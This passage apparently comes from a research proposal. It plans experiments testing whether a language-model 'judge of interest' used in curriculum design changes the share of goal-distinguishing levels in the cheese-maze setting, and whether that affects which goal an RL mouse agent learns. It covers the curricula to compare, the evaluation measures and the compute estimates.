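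Much of the answer would come before training any agent with the judge. The researchers would save agents at several points in ordinary training, generate levels with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, and have the judge decide which are interestingly new given what each agent does well. If the filter gives distinguishing levels an average weight of w_d and all other levels an average weight of w_n, their share after filtering is

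α′ = α w_d / (α w_d + (1 − α) w_n).

Suppose α is 1% and rejected levels keep a weight of 0.001, as in OMNI. A judge that accepts half of the distinguishing levels and 5% of the others would raise the share of distinguishing levels to 9%, while a judge with these rates swapped would lower it to 0.1%. Judging by the earlier results for domain randomization, this difference could affect which goal the mouse learns.

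The judge should see some descriptions that give the position of the cheese and others that leave it out. Otherwise, a bad result could come from the wording and not from the judge's sense of what is interesting. OMNI also compares each task with those it has already accepted, so the weights may depend on which other levels are in the set. The researchers would therefore have to filter whole sets of levels instead of judging each one alone.

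They would then train agents to see whether the change in α′ affects what the agents learn. One set of runs could compare six curricula:

- domain randomization
- learning progress alone
- learning progress with the judge of interest
- learning progress with a random filter that accepts as many levels as the judge
- learning progress with the same language model choosing levels that would separate rival goals
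- prioritized level replay, which selects by regret

The random filter matters because any filter leaves the agent with fewer different levels, which could itself change what it learns. Using the same language model for both kinds of judgment would show how much the results depend on the question it is asked. A run generates over a million levels, too many for the model to judge individually, so the researchers could train a small network to imitate its judgments, much as Motif does with preferences.

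The main result would be the return on distinguishing levels that no agent had trained on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 256 of these for each evaluation. They also measured the return on ordinary levels and the return under the proxy goal, for example by counting how often the mouse reached the corner. These measures help tell a mouse that pursues the proxy from one that is bad at navigating.

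The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Each training run in either of the cheese worlds took Abdel Sadek and colleagues between 40 and 80 minutes on one graphics processor. Testing six curricula at seven values of α (including 0 and 1 as baselines), with eight repetitions each, would take 336 runs. At 80 minutes per run, that is about 450 hours per world, not counting the language model. For comparison, the team's main experiments took 1,200 hours.

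Language models have probably read about mice that run to the corner and agents that ignore coins, so they might name these proxies from memory. The test would therefore also need new worlds with unfamiliar objects and unpublished proxies. The model that judges interest should be tested in these worlds too, since it might call a task that moves the cheese interesting only because it recognizes the mouse experiment.
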